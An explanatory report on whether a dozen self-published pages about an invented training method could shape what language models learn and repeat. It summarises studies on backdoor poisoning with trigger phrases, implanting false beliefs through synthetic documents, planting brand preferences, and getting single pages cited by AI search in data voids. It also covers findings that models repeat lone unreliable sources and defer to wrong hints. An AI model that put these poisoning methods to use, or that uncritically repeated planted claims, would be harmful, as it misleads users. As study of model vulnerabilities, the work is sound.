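- **Recognising the name:** it treats Ferrant averaging as a way to train neural networks.
- **Repeating the description:** it can explain the method roughly as the inventor does.
- **Asserting the claim:** it tells a user, as a fact, that the method halves the compute.
- **Using the claim in reasoning:** it includes the saving in a training budget for a user who never mentioned the method.

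A model might repeat the description accurately, credit the inventor and still not assert that the method works.

These outcomes are hard to test because a model can guess the answers, which was also a problem with bixonimania, the invented eye disease. A model that had seen none of the thirteen pages could guess from the name that the method averages something, and a twofold saving is a safe guess too. A better question would be which saved copies of the weights the method averages.

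Models can also store a fact without being able to recall it on demand. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing part and asked it to supply that part. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text. Two of the questions gave the original answer and asked for the subject.

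The best models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. When models reasoned first, they could recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Models also found backward questions harder than forward ones, except when they only had to recognise the answer in a list.

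A model might therefore complete a sentence from the preprint on Ferrant averaging but never mention the method when a user asks for ways to save compute. The 95 percent figure doesn't apply to the preprint or the declined draft, because the facts in the test came from published Wikipedia articles, which nearly every developer trains on.

### What each exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn invented facts with each exposure. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued the training with a few made-up passages mixed in, such as one about a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the details jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text.

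The jump was largest when the test repeated a sentence word for word, smaller when it paraphrased one, and smallest when it asked for a conclusion that required combining several sentences. This suggests that a model learns to repeat a description more easily than to reason with it.

The researchers also compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases. Identical copies raised the probabilities more at first, but that gain faded faster, and by the end of the run the two were about equal. If the same is true of Ferrant averaging, six exact mirrors that survived deduplication would help a model learn the claim about as much as six rewordings.

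*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest controlled evidence on whether a model would learn a claim that appears on a dozen pages. Lu and Zhang mixed short biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages, with each person's biography appearing between 1 and 256 times in varied wording. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts they could recall rose from 20 percent at about 10 exposures to 80 percent at about 100.

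These models had only about 40 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens, 7 percent of which were biographies. In the test, the models had to finish sentences from the training text, so it measured only whether they could repeat a fact.

Lu and Zhang found that models trained with 4-bit numbers, which take less computation than the usual 16-bit ones, needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The models' average prediction error on web text was only about 2 percent worse, so a developer who watched only that average could miss the loss of rare facts.

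Commercial models are much larger, which should help them learn more from each exposure, but they also train on far more text about other things. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured this dilution by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with certain texts inserted up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised a text less well. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

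A page on Ferrant averaging might therefore have more effect in the shorter stage after Olmo 3's main pretraining, where one page makes up a larger share of the text and the model has less training left in which to forget it.

Models may also find it harder to learn a claim about an unfamiliar name. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes further pretraining finished models on new documents. The best predictor of whether a model learned updated information about a person, place or other entity was how often that entity had appeared in its original training data. The models learned little about rare entities, and they never learned the new information about several of them.

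### Twenty-four false facts

These experiments mostly tested recall. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents it takes to make a model treat a false statement as true, and how deeply it does so. They used 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What contradicts it in the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
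| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Related science |
| Glaring error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Almost everything on the subject |

For each fact, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that presented it as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, which was already trained as a chatbot, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text.

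They tested for belief in three ways: whether the model used the fact in tasks that did not mention it, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true statements.

Researchers trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how much text it takes for a model to absorb a false fact. The models usually began to agree with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they strongly agreed with the more plausible false facts when asked directly, but the glaringly false ones needed more text.

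For the more plausible facts, the researchers could use far fewer documents, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same, without weakening the model's belief. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 is therefore better understood as a count of exposures than of distinct documents.

Variety mattered more when the model had to apply the fact. In another comparison, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different instructions they used to produce them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about the fact's consequences. Copies and rewordings of one inventor's text are closer to the paraphrases, so they should be better at teaching a model to assert the claim than to reason with it.

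One of the false facts closely resembles a self-promotional technical claim. According to the invented documents, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, an effect known as "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring". The researchers then asked the finetuned model to improve a trading algorithm. Their request didn't name the effect, but it did mention that traders' orders cluster at certain percentages, which was a strong hint. The model proposed adding the effect to the algorithm and cited Marconi's research, so it was clearly using the claim and not just reciting it.

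The beliefs were also hard to change. Most survived when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the beliefs over four turns. More time to reason made almost no difference, and a separate reasoning model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

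Prior plausibility was the best predictor of success. Before finetuning, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This explained about 60 percent of the differences in success between facts on most of their tests. The claim that averaging weights gives a twofold saving would probably start with a fairly high probability, since it resembles many real claims.

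The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. The models believed the facts about equally whether the researchers rewrote the documents to name famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests. Even when a notice at the top of every document stated that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false, it had little effect on belief, except in the glaring errors.

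### When no text contradicts the claim

Claims about Ferrant averaging are most like the false facts about events after the model's training data ends, because nobody has published anything that contradicts the inventor. Slocum and colleagues tried to detect their false facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe could tell most of the false technical facts from true ones, but it missed every false fact about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

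The model already showed some of this agreement before the finetuning. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, and in the false versions the surprising thing did not happen, so the original model already found many of the false versions likely. It was also familiar with the names Indonesia and BRICS. A model has no earlier belief about Ferrant averaging to give up, but it has to learn the name from scratch.

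In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied how much of the training text was false. They gave each of 52 well-established facts a false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France, and continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on texts that stated one version or the other.

| Share of texts with the false version | Share of false answers afterwards |
|---|---|
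| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

The true answers did better than the false ones even when each had half the texts, presumably because the models had already learned them. Ferrant averaging corresponds to the last row because all its pages support the inventor, although there is far less text in total.

The shifts were also abrupt. A model's preference often stayed the same through a long stretch of training and then flipped within a short one. Part of this abruptness may come from the measurement, which records only which of two answers the model assigns the higher probability. Even if the probabilities change smoothly, the recorded preference flips when they cross. Either way, a model that shows no sign of having absorbed a claim after fifty exposures may be close to adopting it.

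### Why finetuning needs less text than pretraining

With only false texts, Churina and colleagues saw a shift after about 100,000 tokens. Spread evenly over 52 facts, that is about 1,900 tokens per fact, or a few pages. This is less alarming for obscure claims than it looks, because the training text consisted entirely of statements about those facts, so each fact came up again before the model had much time to forget it.

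The false documents made up half of the training set in Slocum and colleagues' main experiment. But thirteen pages spread evenly over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 450 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues saw the gains from their invented passages fade over far shorter gaps.

Concentrated training also makes a model mention the subject unusually often. A model finetuned on a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when a user asked how regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases in general. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each false document with a special marker both reduced this tendency, but the final models still mentioned their facts somewhat more often than the original model did. A model given the same documents during pretraining would be less likely to develop this tendency.

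The range of 2,000 to 10,000 exposures is therefore probably too low for pretraining. Nobody has tested this by putting the same 24 facts into a pretraining set.

### Two hundred and fifty documents and a trigger

A much smaller number has become well known from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added training documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random tokens, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

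The attack worked on models of every size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens.

The models in this experiment learned to switch from normal text to random noise, which had no content to remember. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Because the documents made no claim, the researchers didn't test whether a model would defend one, apply it or recognise it in other words, so the results don't show that 250 web pages could make any model believe anything.

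Like the phrase in the experiment, "Ferrant averaging" is rare, appears in only a few documents, and is always followed by the same kind of text. The result makes it more believable that a few hundred documents could teach a model to follow the name with the inventor's description. But the model would have to learn particular words and numbers, which is harder than learning to produce noise.

The near-constant count also seems to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra text they train on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained some models of the same size on two to four times as much clean text and found similar results. The two teams measured different things, and reproducing a passage may be more sensitive to dilution than responding to a trigger, though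 neither team tested this.

Continued training on clean text can also slowly make a learned trigger less reliable, as Souly and colleagues found with a model they had taught to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared.

### What survives later training

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a training set, also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short statements favouring one well-known brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentences with the brand names swapped.

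After pretraining, the researchers trained the models to answer as assistants (instruction tuning), using data that contained none of the brand statements. The table shows how many percentage points more often these models preferred the promoted brand than models trained without the statements did.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens planted: after pretraining | After instruction tuning | 0.1% planted: after pretraining | After instruction tuning |
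|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, the effect of pretraining was about the same at every size, but larger models lost more of it afterwards. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the two largest models kept almost none of the effect.

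The lower rate, 0.001 percent, still represents a lot of text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that rate amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 statements of 50 tokens each. The smallest model trained on about 500 such statements. This difference may be why the effect at that rate grew with model size.

The loss of the preference after instruction tuning is encouraging, but it may not apply to obscure claims, because a preference between Boeing and Airbus competes with a great deal of other text about both companies. Instruction tuning might also have changed how the models respond to questions without erasing what they had learned. Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards. The results from Slocum and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they finetuned a finished chatbot, and most of the beliefs they trained into it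 never had to survive instruction tuning.

### What a dozen pages would do

Earlier estimates of how often a model would train on text about Ferrant averaging vary widely. If Olmo 3's filters treated the inventor's pages like average web pages, fewer than two of the thirteen would get through. If all thirteen got through and each appeared seven times, the model would train on 91 copies.

| Case | Exposures | Surrounding text | What the model learned |
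|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrant averaging, average filtering | fewer than 2 | 5.9 trillion tokens | Unknown |
| Ferrant averaging, best case for the inventor | 91 | 5.9 trillion tokens | Unknown |
| Lu and Zhang | 10–100 | 0.9 billion tokens | To complete a sentence about a fact |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 6–260 billion tokens | To produce gibberish after a trigger |
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000–10,000 | About one web page per document | To assert a false fact |

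A large model would probably identify Ferrant averaging as a training method, mainly from clues in the name and the question. A correct answer would therefore show little about whether the model had learned anything from the pages.

A model is unlikely to be able to repeat the inventor's description after one or two exposures, and it is unknown whether 91 would be enough. Ninety-one is near the top of the range in which Lu and Zhang's models learned most facts, but a commercial model would have thousands of times as many parameters and more than 6,000 times as much other text in its training data. No experiment shows which difference matters more.

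Thirteen pages are unlikely to be enough for a model to produce, from its weights alone, the claim that the method halves the compute. Even in the inventor's best case, the model would see the claim far fewer than 2,000 times, the point at which belief began to appear in a setting that made learning much easier. However, a user who asks "Why does Ferrant averaging halve the compute?" supplies the claim in the question, and a model might accept it and make up an explanation without having learned anything about the method.

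The least likely outcome is that a model would recommend the method to a user who had not mentioned it. The model would have to recall the name unprompted and connect it to a practical problem. The thirteen pages have little of the variety that helped Slocum and colleagues' models do this.

A model might be more likely to learn the claim from the inventor's sentence in an existing Wikipedia article than from all thirteen pages. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, including rare ones. Many of those facts probably appeared in other sources too, so the result may not hold for a claim that only one person has made. Developers might also turn the article into practice questions and answers, as Olmo 3's developers did with other Wikipedia text. If one question was how to reduce the cost of training a neural network, the model could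 learn the inventor's claim as the correct answer.

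## Does a model take account of who is making the claim?

Someone who learned that only the inventor had ever vouched for Ferrant averaging would probably discount claims about it. A model could do the same when answering a question, by comparing the sources in its prompt, such as pages from a web search, and relying on the better ones. It could also do so during training, by learning more from documents that look reliable. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately and know much more about the first.

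### Which source wins when two disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. The researchers built 7,440 of these pairs about fictional people, places, organisations and other subjects, so no model could know the answer from its training. They also invented the tables' sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

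Each model chose between the two values, first without sources and then with a source on each table. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer. If a model gave 1986 a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 60 percent when the table with 1986 was attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, its preference for the registry was 10 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

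The 13 models were Qwen2.5 (four sizes), OLMo 2 (three), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (three) and Gemma 3 (three), with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users.

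Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't simply favouring large numbers.

This ranking is sensible for a birth date, which a civil registry should have on record. But without sources, the models had no basis for choosing. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models still gave it a probability below 4 percent.

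### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a weak source could beat a strong one by repetition. They set one government table against social media users in three ways.

| What supported the social media answer | Average shift caused by the change | Which source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
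| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models barely responded to a second user who agreed when both names were on one table, but they switched sides when a single user's table appeared twice. This is almost the opposite of what they should have done, because a second user's agreement could be some evidence, while repeating a table adds none. The prompt named the source each time, so the models could have recognized the repeat and ignored it.

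Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but it consistently restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

Finetuning worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a "teacher" that stayed fixed and a "student" that they trained. The student learned to give the teacher's original answer whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. Its penalty was:

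0.2 × KL(teacher without repeat ‖ student without repeat) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without repeat ‖ student with repeat)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition. A short final stage used only the first term.

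The training examples included only newspapers and individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on government and social media sources, and added an instruction to consider credibility. The results below are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Government against | Preference for government, before → after | Shift caused by repeating the other side, before → after |
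|---|---|---|
| No source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.6 |
| Social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

The training method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preference. Repetition was strong enough to reverse both preferences before the training but not afterwards, although the remaining margin over social media was only about 2 points.

The researchers tested this on one small model, and all their experiments used short tables and forced choices, with no step-by-step reasoning. Real web pages repeat a claim in different words and at greater length, so the results may not apply to them. The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and no known study has repeated the experiment with newer ones.

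### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Models are often better at judging a source than at acting on that judgment. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and gave them three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one disagreed. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the bad source.

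The table gives the failure rate when the bad source was a 4chan post and the good source, if any, was a *Britannica* article.

| Model | Only the bad source has the answer | The sources disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, almost always chose *Britannica* when it contradicted 4chan, so they could tell the two apart. When 4chan was the only source, they repeated its answer at least 95 percent of the time. Claims like the one about Ferrant averaging also have only one source.

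The models could also identify unreliable sources. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a piece of fan fiction as creative writing that needed corroboration. It found none, but its final summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

In a further test, Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted contradictory details into pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Failure rates were higher than with the invented documents, at 28.8 percent for GPT-4o and 24.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to distinguish. Weak and strong preprints also look much alike.

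Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that models were even less sensitive to the quality of real news sites. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular site gave a different number. A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more for reliable sites. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

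The models could partly tell which sites were reliable. When they had to rate each site first, their ratings correlated with an established reliability score at 0.41. The changes in their answers followed their own ratings fairly well (0.46) but the established score hardly at all (0.09). So asking for a rating helped, but the models misjudged sites and only partly applied their own ratings.

These results probably differ from the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found because they compared broad types of source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared sites of the same type. A model that prefers a government agency to a social media user may still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. If the same is true of research papers, a model would favour a preprint over a forum post without distinguishing good preprints from bad ones.

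### Experts, professors and a dog

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is, so the model doesn't need to recognise its name. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B this way. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence attributing a wrong answer to someone. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model switched to that answer.

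| The wrong answer came from | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 17.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 66.0 |
| Most people who saw the question | 9.1 | 12.9 | 20.4 | 9.1 |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 7.4 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 7.0 | 2.1 | 28.2 | 8.8 |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 9.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 58.6 |

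An unnamed "subject expert" influenced every model the most. Gemma and Claude also responded to the source's stated accuracy, while Qwen switched about equally often whether the source was described as usually wrong or usually right. GPT-5.4 rarely switched for any of the three sources.

Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake, since the models had no information showing that the researchers had made up the expert's answer. Some of the models' correct first answers may also have been guesses, which would be a good reason to reconsider them. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and did not measure how often a model would have switched to the same wrong answer without a hint.

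In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, on questions with four options. They added hints that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right, let the models reason before answering, and compared the results with Bayes' rule. The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had almost equal influence. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least 7.4 on average. A factor of 7.4 would raise an answer's probability from 25 percent to about 71 percent.

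For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers also replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds by:

3r / (1 − r)

A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so the formula gives 1 and the hint should change nothing. A hint from a less accurate predictor should make the suggested answer less likely. But both models' answers shifted towards the hint at 25 percent accuracy and even at 0 percent. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have made the hint 361 times as strong, but it became only about 4.3 times as strong for Qwen and 1.5 times for Gemma.

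Warnings about the source helped only partly. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved both models slightly towards the suggested answer. The models could reject an answer when a professor said directly that it was wrong, but they had more trouble inferring this from a description of the source.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest large commercial models in any of these studies. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Given the differences in the table above, those models may not behave like any one of their predecessors.

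### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The experiments so far concern text in a prompt. In pretraining, a model usually sees a document without its web address or any record of who published it, so it would have to infer the source's quality from the text itself.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, proposed that models learn to distinguish more reliable sources from less reliable ones. A Wikipedia article helps a model predict many other documents, while a 4chan post helps much less, so training might lead the model to absorb more from text that resembles Wikipedia.

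They tested the idea by finetuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, they gave famous people random names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts defined these names, and others used them in questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names with the same two tags, but without questions and answers to show which were right.

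The model then answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so it could have learned the difference only from how accurate the definitions with each tag had been in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant. It was stronger in larger models and when the tag predicted accuracy better, and it disappeared when the tag did not predict accuracy at all.

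One result doesn't fit well with the idea that models learn to trust good sources. On a test that asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages. The result at least suggests that a model doesn't automatically treat a source with no track record as unreliable, and the inventor of an obscure method usually has no track record.

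Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar effect with ordinary writing styles. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When newspaper-style and novel-style texts disagreed, the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 63.9 percent of the time. The figure was 59.1 percent for scientific reports over social media posts, and 59.5 percent for correctly spelled texts over poorly spelled ones.

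The model seemed to favour the kinds of text that usually agreed with the rest of its training data. Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and added texts that mostly supported one of them. The model then favoured that group on new disagreements where no other text supported either side. They also removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels by giving both equal support, and reversed it by supporting the novels nine times as often.

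### Why prestigious names made no difference

These findings seem to conflict with the later result from Slocum and colleagues that naming famous institutions had almost no effect on what models believed. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The source's record of accuracy is probably the most important factor. The tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues predicted accuracy perfectly. Famous names are a much weaker guide, because they appear on the web in true statements, false ones and jokes. The tag experiment also showed that a weaker link between source and accuracy produces a smaller effect.

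The amount of text also differed. Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents that all supported the same false fact, and so much agreement could hide a small effect of the source's credibility. The source might matter more for a claim that appears in only a dozen documents, but nobody has tested this.

Finally, responding to a text's style is different from responding to its author's name. Slocum and colleagues saw weaker belief after they removed technical language, which fits the preference for formal text. But Li and colleagues found that their model also learned faster from formal texts when nothing contradicted them, so such texts may be easier to learn from. If so, the model need not have learned anything about trust.

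Slocum and colleagues found that belief was stronger when the documents agreed with each other and when they stated the false fact directly. These features mattered more than realism, and an inventor's pages naturally have both.

### What a title, a DOI and ten copies add

Suppose the inventor of Ferrant averaging is a professor, his preprint has a DOI, and a chatbot finds the preprint and several of the copies.

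His title might help less than he would expect if another named person disagreed with him. When Schuster and colleagues gave one of two conflicting individuals a title such as "Prof." or "PhD", most models shifted only slightly towards that person. The much larger effects of a "subject expert" and a professor come from experiments where the hint conflicted only with the model's own answer, not with another source. No other source contradicts the claims about Ferrant averaging either, and a model is unlikely to have its own answer.

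None of these studies tested whether adding a DOI makes a model favor a claim. It might, by making the preprint look properly sourced, since all 13 models preferred claims with a named source to claims without one.

The copies could matter most if someone tested the method. An engineer might publish a careful test showing no saving, and a chatbot might retrieve it along with four copies of the inventor's text. The copies add almost nothing to the evidence, as the earlier calculation showed, but the experiments with repeated tables suggest they could still outweigh the engineer's report. A reasoning model might do better, since o3 and o4-mini were good at choosing between sources that openly disagreed. But those tests set one bad source against one good one, without repeating the bad one.

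Until someone publishes such a test, the chatbot has only the inventor's account. The models in *The SMeL Test* usually repeated a lone source even when it was 4chan, and they would have less reason to reject a professor's preprint. Rejecting the preprint outright wouldn't be a fair answer either. These experiments counted only whether a model adopted a source's answer or declined to, so they don't show how often it would tell the user that the claim came only from the inventor.

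## Does the answer come from training or from live search?

A fluent answer about Ferrant averaging is weak evidence that the model learned about the method in training, though the inventor may conclude that it did. The chatbot could have searched the web and paraphrased the inventor's preprint, as chatbots usually do when they find no other source. It could also have taken the claim from the wording of the question, or guessed.

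According to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, chatbots search the web for some prompts, particularly on obscure topics that their training data probably doesn't cover. An answer without links could still come from a search. In five of the 504 answers collected for that study, the chatbot used a web page without citing it. All five came from Google's Gemini.

A correction posted online can change a search-based answer within days, but a claim the model learned in training stays in its weights until the developer trains it again.

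### Tests that separate the two routes

The most direct test is to switch search off and ask again. Many developers offer their models through an API where search is optional, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model offline. The question should be about a detail that is hard to guess. Asking the same question about a made-up method that appears nowhere online shows how much a model can produce by guessing.

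If the model gives the right detail with search off, it almost certainly learned that detail in training. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, because models often fail to recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found.

Another test compares models trained before and after the claim appeared. If the inventor posted his preprint in June 2025, a model whose training data ends in March 2025 can't have learned from it. If only a later model gives a detail with search off, that detail probably came from text published between the two cutoffs. But developers' stated cutoff dates are approximate, and later stages of training can include newer text. Newer models may also be better at guessing, so this comparison should include the made-up method too.

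A short delay between posting and answer suggests that the answer came from live search, as in the reported case of Copilot and bixonimania. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted articles online and asked about them every day on ten AI-search platforms, which search the web and write answers with links. The platforms that cited the articles took from 24 hours to more than five days to do so. To rule out guesses, the researchers put made-up names and numbers in the articles and checked that the platforms didn't produce them before the articles went online.

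They deleted the articles after eleven days. Citations fell over the next four days but did not stop. Deleting a page can't change a model's weights, so the fall is further evidence that the answers came from live search. The remaining citations don't show that the models learned the articles in training, because search systems can keep old copies of pages.

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the claim. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training data that match parts of an answer from one of the institute's models word for word. A match for "Ferrant averaging" would show that the model had trained on text about the method, though not that this text produced the answer. Most commercial developers keep their data private. Common Crawl's public index is only a partial substitute, since a developer may have filtered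 out a page that the index lists or collected a missing page some other way.

The wording of the question may explain Gemini's answer about bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine reports that some of the questions mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The newest models are no longer suitable for testing whether the original preprints reached the weights, because they may have trained on news reports about the hoax. A model whose training data ends between May 2024 and April 2026 would be better. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its training data is also public.

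### One page in a data void

The data-void study tested how often search alone brings a single page to users. Its researchers invented claims on subjects with little or no online text. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the team had coined, as places where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off. The researchers drafted 90 ideas and kept 56, after checking that each was harmless and that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about it.

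They published one page of 700 to 1,000 words about each claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a sceptical question about each claim. The page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers. The chatbots cited it in 144 answers, used it without a link in 5, and only listed it among their sources in 7.

The type of site made the largest difference. The table shows how often a page appeared.

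| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site that they left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure of 31 percent depends on how many pages the researchers put on each type of site, so it isn't an estimate for the whole web.

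The chatbots expressed doubt about the page in only 40 (26.8 percent) of the 149 answers that cited or used one, for example by calling it unverified. They did so in 41 percent of these answers when the question was sceptical, 25 percent when it was excited, and 16 percent when it was neutral. Asking sceptically had no clear effect, however, on whether the page appeared at all.

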